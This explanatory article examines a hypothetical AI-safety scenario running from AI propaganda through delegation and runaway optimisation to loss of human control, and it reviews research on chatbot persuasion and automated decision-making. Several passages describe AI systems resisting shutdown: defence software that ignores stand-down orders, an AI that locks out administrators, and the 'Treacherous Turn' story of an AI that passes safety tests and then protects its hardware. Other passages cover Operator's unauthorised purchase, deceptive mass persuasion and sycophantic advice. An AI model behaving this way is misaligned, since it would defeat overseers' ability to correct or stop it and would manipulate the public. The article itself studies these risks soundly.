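# From AI propaganda to loss of human control: a four-step scenario and its causal links

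## What is the four-step scenario and who argues for its parts?

The path from AI propaganda to loss of human control is a hypothetical scenario from AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In it, people first use AI to persuade and deceive one another on a large scale. They then give automated systems authority in financial markets and in war. The systems pursue their objectives further than their makers intended, and eventually nobody can stop them.

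For example, two neighbouring states might quarrel over a strait. Each government floods its own citizens' phones with deepfakes (realistic AI-made audio, images or video of something that did not happen) and with messages that a language model has tailored to each reader. Voters come to believe that an attack is close and that human commanders would respond too slowly, so they accept their governments' decision to let software fire without an officer's approval. Investment firms, watching the same news, leave their trading to programs that can sell in milliseconds. One night a faulty sensor reports a launch. One side's defence software strikes, the other side's strikes back, and the trading programs, which are meant to limit losses, keep selling as their own sales push prices down. Officers order the defence software to stand down, but it keeps firing because it learned in training to treat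 such orders as likely enemy forgeries.

The story has four steps:

1. **Persuasion.** People use AI to change what large numbers of others believe, often by manipulation, which is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses.
2. **Delegation.** People give automated systems authority to trade or to use force without prior approval.
3. **Runaway optimisation.** The systems go on pursuing a measurable stand-in for what people want after the pursuit has begun to harm the thing it stood for.
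4. **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably correct, pause, override or shut down the systems.

The scenario connects these steps with three causal claims: persuasion makes delegation more likely, delegation makes runaway optimisation more likely, and runaway optimisation makes loss of control more likely. Each claim could be false even if both of the steps it connects occur. For example, AI propaganda may work, and armies may hand decisions to machines for reasons unrelated to it.

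The chain is a composite. Different authors have argued for different stretches of it, and no standard text sets out the whole.

### The basic concepts

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, an agent might find a cheap flight, enter the card details and pay, whereas a chatbot that is not an agent might only suggest the flight. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase after a user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before irreversible steps such as purchases.

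Delegated autonomy is the authority people give an automated system to act without prior human approval. Stix and colleagues split it into two parts. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as a trading program's connection to an exchange. Permissions are the authorisations to use them, such as a rule that the program may sell up to a million dollars of shares without asking. People can withhold either one, however capable the system is. They warn, however, that a future system might manipulate badly informed users into granting more of both. This is one version of the link from persuasion to delegation, though here the system itself does the persuading, and it targets a user rather than the public.

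Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. In the story of the strait, the defence software's disregard of its own officers is misalignment, while the faulty sensor is just a malfunction. Stix and colleagues think either could set off a loss of control, so solving misalignment would not remove all of the danger.

An intervention is any human act that corrects, pauses, overrides or shuts down an AI system. Loss of control is a state in which people cannot reliably intervene in AI systems whose actions matter. Official definitions vary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers Operator's unwanted purchase. The International AI Safety Report, a multi-country scientific review, requires "no clear path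 to regaining control", a condition the purchase plainly does not meet.

Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four current definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 whose outcomes they could price. They rated these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

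- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold the authors took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Operator's purchase belongs here, and the authors do not count deviation as loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists.
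- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is maximal and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The grades help distinguish a rogue purchase from a catastrophe, but they measure damage better than control. The authors used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so a trading program that destroyed ten billion dollars in a minute and then stopped when first told to would score as highly persistent. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control events, because they considered it too uncertain to estimate in dollars.

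In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) can cause this loss through disruption alone. They add that writers often assume losing control of an AI system means losing control of what people care about, without explaining how one would lead to the other. A firm that cannot stop its chatbot, for example, may still control nearly everything else.

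### Who has argued for which part

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) comes closest to covering all four steps. It sorts the dangers into four categories by cause. Malicious use is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The AI race is competition that pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. Organisational risks are accidents in the organisations that build and run AI. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests.

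Persuasion appears under malicious use. The authors expect personalised disinformation, some of it delivered by chatbots that people trust as friends, to drive people into closed groups that distrust all outside information. This would make the public worse at solving any shared problem, including what to do about AI. Delegation appears under the AI race, and runaway optimisation and loss of control appear under rogue AIs.

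Hendrycks and colleagues describe all four steps, but the links between them are uneven. In their story of automated warfare, military leaders hand over the power to retaliate because new weapons leave them no time to respond and they do not trust their rivals to hold back. That choice does not depend on propaganda. When Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how their risks connect, they tie manipulation to the undermining of democracy and to entrenched totalitarian rule, not to the automation of weapons or markets. The nearest they come is a passage on fact-checking AIs, where a public swamped by falsehood might come to depend on machines to decide what is true, which is a kind of delegation but very different from handing over missile defence.

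They say more about the later links. They argue that a race can leave developers too little time to learn how to control their systems, and that AI weapons would make a loss of control, the last step, deadlier. The point about weapons leaves open whether that step becomes more likely. In a second story, "Treacherous Turn", an AI system passes its maker's safety tests and works helpfully until so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. It protects its hardware against being switched off only after reaching that point. It gains authority because it is useful, again without any propaganda. The authors offer both stories as illustrations, which show only that such a sequence is conceivable.

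The fullest account of how persuasion could lead to power is fictional. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), follows a secret group called the Omega team, whose AI, Prometheus, learns to improve itself. The team first earns money from online piecework, then founds a media company that sells animated series. Within a year it adds free news channels, which carry no advertising and run at a loss. At first these channels mainly win trust, through good local reporting and by giving each political faction its own channel. About two years after its launch, Prometheus starts persuading viewers in earnest, using sequences of videos that each shift the viewer's opinion a little and make the next video attractive. Parties that use the team's slogans and run candidates picked by Prometheus win election after election, until an alliance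 controlled by the team acts as a world government.

In this story, as in the four-step scenario, control of the media comes before political power, but the rest of the story differs. The team keeps Prometheus off the internet, runs its code inside sealed virtual machines, and stays out of the lucrative games market because a game might let it escape. At the end of the excerpt the humans are still in charge of the AI, or believe they are, though they rely on its advice for almost everything. The propaganda also promotes peace, building support for cutting military budgets and taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. An AI able to persuade whole electorates could persuade them to oppose automated war as easily as to support it, so whether persuasion leads to delegation depends on who is doing the persuading and what they want.

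### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. This distinction helps explain why the scenario's parts fit together so awkwardly.

Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one overwhelming system. The standard example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, which seizes the world's resources and removes the people who might switch it off. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot reverse. The two kinds of risk differ in where the disturbance starts (one system or many), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors), and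 how it grows (rapid acceleration or slow compounding).

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has destroyed jobs faster than workers could retrain, and AI trading programs amplify one another's swings. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, distrust caused by the propaganda hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

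Much of the four-step scenario appears there, but arranged differently. Propaganda and the automation of markets develop side by side and weaken the same society, but propaganda does not cause the automation. It does the most damage at the end, when people need to cooperate and cannot. If this is right, persuasion could greatly affect the outcome even if it never leads anyone to delegate anything.

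One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but poor evidence of permanent collapse, since those economies went on functioning. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to substantiate the hypothesis. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is similarly careful, using the record of social media as a guide to where harms might build up, not as proof that AI will have the same effects.

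Persuasion and delegation look like accumulative risk, since many people and institutions take part for their own reasons and no single message or trading licence is a catastrophe. Runaway optimisation and loss of control look more like decisive risk, in which particular systems keep pursuing an objective and people fail to stop them. In the first two steps, then, people use AI, often against other people, whereas in the last two, AI systems themselves act against what people want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that they can do so without malice.

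The fit is not perfect. Many modest trading programs can get out of control collectively even if none is overwhelmingly powerful, and some authors describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose their influence without any decisive moment. Persuasion can also return at the end of the chain. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has raised the possibility that an AI might talk people out of switching it off. Still, the change of actor matters for the evidence. Studies of propaganda are about voters, governments and media, and a finding that AI-written messages change minds is almost no evidence about whether an AI agent would resist being shut down.

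### How to test a link

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also holds that no universal sequence leads from an AI capability to existential harm, and treats the arrows between stages as possibilities that someone still has to investigate. The four-step scenario needs the same treatment. For any link, the chance of the later step is a sum over two cases:

P(later) = P(earlier) × P(later | earlier) + P(no earlier) × P(later | no earlier)

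Here P(later | earlier) means the probability of the later step given that the earlier one has happened. A link requires this to be higher than P(later | no earlier), but that alone is not enough, because cheaper and more capable AI could increase both propaganda and automated trading even if neither affected the other. The test is whether the later step would still happen without the earlier one if everything else, including the technology, rivalries and commercial pressures, stayed the same.

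## How far can AI shift what large numbers of people believe?

The word "propaganda" covers three activities that work in different ways. The first is persuasive conversation, in which a chatbot argues with one person and answers objections as they come up. The second is fabricated evidence, such as a deepfake of a general announcing an attack, which gives people false facts that they may reason from sensibly. The third is cheap mass production, which lets a campaign produce thousands of posts and texts that most readers will never answer.

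Most of the experiments have studied conversations, and they have found large effects. Whether such effects would change what an electorate believes depends on how many people have these conversations, how long the effects last and what the other side does in the meantime.

### Persuasive conversation

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a survey experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, then chat with a model instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again. A control group does not have this conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

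*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind on what makes a model persuasive, covering tens of thousands of British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. The further training that follows could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the paper's estimate for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

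The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how far a given reply will move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts differed too little for the choice to matter much. Still, the result for the small model means that a group without much money or computing power could build a persuasive chatbot outside any safeguards that the large companies impose.

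Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Telling the model about a participant's opinions, age, gender and party added less than half a point on average. So in the story of the strait, tailoring the messages to each reader was probably one of the less important things the two governments did.

Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the plain instruction. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

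Those claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims made under such conditions were inaccurate.

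The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. In the study, one model made more false claims when told to use fabricated information, but it was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on the study, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of good ones.

### Voters, advertisements and expert humans

An opinion on a policy may be easier to change than a preference between two famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates during real campaigns. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in late summer 2024, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting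 one of them. People whose chatbot supported the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by two to four points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, before the 2025 elections, the shift was roughly ten points.

According to a referee in the published *Peer Review File*, around a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The referee was commenting on an earlier version of the paper, which had only the American data.

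The largest shift came on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points when the chatbot argued for the measure. Opinions about Trump were presumably too settled to move that far. Few voters have settled opinions about the rules for automated trading or weapons, so the ballot measure may be the better guide to how far AI could shift opinion on those subjects.

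Accuracy was uneven here too, with chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates making more inaccurate claims. Scientific American says this pattern held across countries and models. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both 2025 studies, Vargiu and Nai point out that this happened even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

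In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots and campaign advertisements on the same participants as part of two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

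The study concludes that frontier models outperform standard campaign advertisements, though the direct evidence is narrower. On the other issue, the minimum wage, the advertisement failed to load, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, and got 5.9 points for the advertisement against 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, which tested newer models, included no advertisements. The treatments also differ in length. A chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, and a campaign can show a short video to many people who would not sit through such a long conversation.

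Chatbots now also out-persuade human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

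Next, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and were able to see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This coaching narrowed the AI's lead only a little. The AI normally answered almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When it was limited to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

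A final experiment measured donations instead of stated opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This makes it less likely that participants in such studies are only telling researchers what the researchers want to hear.

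The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which fits the idea that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. But Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 2025 British study and found no overall gain in persuasion. The prompt made Anthropic's Claude more persuasive and nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5. In the election experiments, barring the chatbots from using facts cut their effect by more than half, but Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. Shorter and slower replies could have the same drawback. Information probably does make most models more persuasive, but nobody has yet cleanly separated its effect from everything else that makes a long, quick answer impressive.

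### From a shifted opinion to a changed vote

A shift of four points on a 100-point scale does not mean that four voters in every hundred change sides. Suppose 100 voters use this scale to rate their preference between two candidates, Ames and Brook. Anyone below 50 votes for Ames and anyone above 50 votes for Brook. All 100 currently prefer Ames: 60 are at 5, 35 are at 30, and 5 are at 48.

A chatbot now moves everyone four points towards Brook. Only the five voters who go from 48 to 52 change their vote. If those five had started at 40, the average shift would have been the same, but no vote would have changed. In a polarised election, where few people are near the middle, a chatbot can make many voters slightly warmer towards a candidate they will still vote against. This is roughly what happened in the American experiment, where the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote,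 according to Science News.

The number of changed votes in a real election then depends on several further quantities:

votes changed = opponents × share reached × share who switch × share who stay switched

Suppose a million people vote and half of them prefer Ames to Brook. If all 500,000 Ames supporters talked to Brook's chatbot and 5% switched, Brook would gain 25,000 votes. If only 2% of Ames supporters talked to it, that would be 10,000 people, and 500 would switch. If a third of those switches lasted until polling day, about 170 would remain. Each switch takes a vote from Ames and gives one to Brook, so the gap would change by about 330 votes in a million.

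The 2% and 5% figures are invented, but the fading is realistic. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The best time for a campaign to hold its conversations would be just before the vote, when every rival is also competing for attention.

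Ames can run a chatbot too. If it wins over as many of Brook's supporters as Brook's chatbot does of Ames's, the net change is zero, however persuasive both chatbots are. Rivals are rarely so evenly matched, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI companies could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But when both sides have similar tools, experiments with only one persuader will overstate what either side gains.

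A rival can also try to make a chatbot less persuasive by accusing it of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when participants perceived it as politically biased. An accusation of bias is easy to make and may work even if it is unfair.

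### Mass-produced messages and deepfakes

A static message is less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. Better models will not necessarily close this gap. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested 720 messages by 24 models on 25,982 American adults and found that each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the one before.

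AI mostly lowers the cost of producing messages. A campaign that once paid people to write each one can now generate as many as it likes, in any style. But readers have no more time than before, so the extra messages largely compete with one another. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to those who do. A mediocre message can therefore persuade more people than a brilliant one if its audience is much larger.

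Text messaging could combine the reach of mass-produced content with the persuasiveness of conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections experimented with AI texting, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. But voters can ignore a campaign's texts much more easily than paid study participants can ignore a researcher's chatbot.

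Deepfakes work differently again, by presenting false evidence instead of arguments. A person who believes a recording is genuine may change their mind for what seems to be a good reason. None of the conversation experiments tests this, so their results cannot be extended to deepfakes.

The best-known cases come from the 2024 US presidential race. As Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Trump circulated an AI-generated image of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him, which Swift publicly corrected.

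The phone calls were meant to keep people at home, which doesn't require changing their political beliefs. Swift's reply shows that the person depicted in a fabrication can counter it by denying it, often to a larger audience. Countering a fabrication is harder when the supposed event is a secret military order, or when the vote is the next morning.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI altered election results in 2024, according to the same article. This makes a large, decisive effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. If one in a hundred people who received the New Hampshire calls had stayed at home, the loss would have been 200 votes, too few to detect in the official count.

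### The sceptical case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), the political communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the best-known argument against alarm, that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. They argue that the large effects many predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed whatever AI contributed.

Their argument was about election outcomes, so it does not depend on chatbots being poor persuaders, a claim that later experiments have made hard to defend. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models have become very good at changing minds, but thinks it may be harder to turn this into real-world influence. Simon uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation separately. By that definition,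 a chatbot that persuades people with accurate facts is doing something ordinary in a democracy.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that, in experiments, persuade people better than human experts do. If the models were as persuasive outside experiments, there should be visible results by now, but Tadepalli finds none.

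A field experiment published in November 2026 tests the sceptics' view more directly than any election can. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some participants. Over the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view of it. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

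The results were converted into a hypothetical ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

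One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they expected almost everyone to encounter the argument. After five weeks, only a third of participants had. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to the service, and by the end 60% of participants had seen basic income mentioned at least once. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

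The rarity of the argument cannot fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive it was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A remark about basic income during a chat about household bills is a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

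Timing also accounts for some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it afterwards and had not formed the groups at random.

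Arguing more often or more forcefully would have put off some users. Even with the restrained version, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that secretly pushed a political view could lose customers, and outsiders could detect the change by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

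The experiment may overstate or understate how far a chatbot could shift people's beliefs in practice. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, so real conditions would probably be less favourable to the persuader. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A determined company could train the model itself to persuade, and its users might have trusted it for years instead of weeks.

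The evidence from 2026 supports Simon and Altay on mass effects. An AI that can outargue a debating champion still has to find people who want to argue, and most people don't. In late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

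Those shares could rise as people come to rely on chatbots for more of their decisions, and a small shift can decide a close election. The 2026 results also concern ordinary voters, whereas a minister or general who consults an AI system every day about a particular decision has chosen the long, detailed conversation that most voters avoid. There are also far fewer ministers and generals to persuade.

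## Does persuasion lead people to hand decisions to AI?

Persuasion could lead people to hand more decisions to AI in at least four ways. Campaigns could weaken the rules that keep people in charge. AI advisers could steer officials and executives towards automation. Users could become so attached to an AI that they let it decide for them. Fakes could become so common that people need AI to tell them what is true. All four are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin, and companies and armies have strong reasons to delegate even if nobody tries to persuade them.

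### Campaigns against regulation

A law that requires a person to approve every large trade or missile launch prevents firms and armies from handing those decisions to AI. If a campaign persuades politicians to drop the law, firms and armies that already wanted to automate can go ahead. The clearest evidence of this effect would be a case in which a campaign defeated such a law and delegation then grew faster than in similar places that had passed one.

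AI companies and their backers tried hard to influence AI policy through the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of the candidates) spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

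The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the spending against him may have contributed, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

By the autumn, both networks were mostly avoiding close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Industry observers thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. In one of the few close races it entered, Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected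 AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

These results suggest that political spending does not easily make the public friendlier to AI and can give opponents something to campaign against. Its effect on politicians is harder to judge. A legislator who watched the Bores race might decide not to write an AI bill for fear of $8 million in hostile advertising, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Leading the Future also spent heavily on safe seats, where money rarely changes the outcome but may earn the winner's goodwill.

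Even a successful campaign of this kind would support only part of the link between persuasion and handing decisions to AI. The midterms tested whether political spending on AI issues could sway voters, which is different from persuasion by AI itself. The main dispute was over how to regulate AI companies, and few voters were deciding whether software should make trades or fire weapons without human approval.

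### Advice to officials and executives

If a minister consults a chatbot that is biased towards automation, the minister might approve systems that a neutral adviser would have questioned. Researchers could test this by giving similar officials chatbots with different leanings and recording what they authorise. Existing experiments have instead used ordinary participants and imaginary or minor decisions.

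Language models seem to favour AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models asked to recommend options in several domains repeatedly rank AI first. The scenario requires more than this. A model that recommends AI companies as an investment, for example, is not recommending that an AI manage the investor's money.

That is still different from the behaviour in the scenario. For example, a model that recommends investing in AI companies is not recommending that an AI manage the investor's money.

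Models also tend to agree with the person asking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each worked through ten of thirty tasks, which ranged from dividing an investment portfolio to judging public policies. They stated their initial leaning before consulting the AI, and its advice disproportionately favoured that leaning. A general who asks about autonomous weapons would therefore probably hear good reasons for the view they already held, whether wary or enthusiastic. Such advice could harden existing views about delegation without moving officials as a group towards it.

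A chatbot set up to argue for one side can change people's decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults to decide on a budget for a fictional city's planned flood barrier, StormShield, which adjusts itself using sensors. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them. Participants made a decision, talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget now rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it now approved it.

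In effect, an AI talked people out of paying for precautions around an automated system, which is close to what the first link requires. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an AI, so some of those people might have changed their minds anyway. Nobody replied on the experts' behalf, as a colleague or rival adviser would in a real ministry, and participants faced no consequences for a wrong decision. They also kept the decision for themselves, so the experiment is evidence that AI can weaken support for safeguards, but not that it can persuade people to give it authority.

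More persuasive wording does not necessarily make people rely on AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people read short profiles and predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation of it. A neutral explanation made people follow the prediction more often than no explanation did. Explanations written to be persuasive did not increase reliance any more than the neutral one, and the most extreme seemed to increase it slightly less. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so participants were not simply learning when to trust the model.

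### Trust and attachment

People might also hand over decisions to an AI because they like it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means existential risk) quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who suggests that AI assistants could manipulate their users emotionally and gradually be given more important tasks, until they effectively control large organisations. To support this, an experiment would have to show that making users more attached to an AI leads them to let it make more decisions.

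Many people have some kind of relationship with an AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social ties with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). These figures don't measure whether people hand decisions to AI, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs still makes the decision.

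In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for users who had stopped making their own decisions. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which a user handed over many personal decisions.

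Handing over decisions or moral judgements was more common among users who were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment may have led them to rely on Claude, or the reverse, and a personal crisis could cause both. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, worrying patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kind of people who submit feedback may have changed.

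Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. This suggests that many people want an AI to decide for them and don't need to be persuaded. A company that trains its models on such ratings could encourage the habit without intending to.

There is little experimental evidence that a warm manner makes people defer to AI. In the flood-barrier study, some participants had an assistant that praised their questions and used emojis, and others had one that related its arguments to their jobs or hobbies. Neither change made people trust the assistant more or had a detectable effect on their decisions. Participants who thought the assistant was competent were more likely to follow its arguments, while emotional trust made no clear difference.

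In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand tasks such as grammar questions to an AI, and they were more likely to do so the more accurate they believed it to be. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that persuasion could increase delegation in a simpler way, by convincing people that the AI is good at the job.

A good opinion of an AI may still not change what people do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave to charity compared with getting no advice. Earlier research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that people may be especially reluctant to delegate decisions with moral consequences.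 If so, trust built up by using AI for shopping and emails may not extend to decisions about the use of force.

### AI as a judge of what is true

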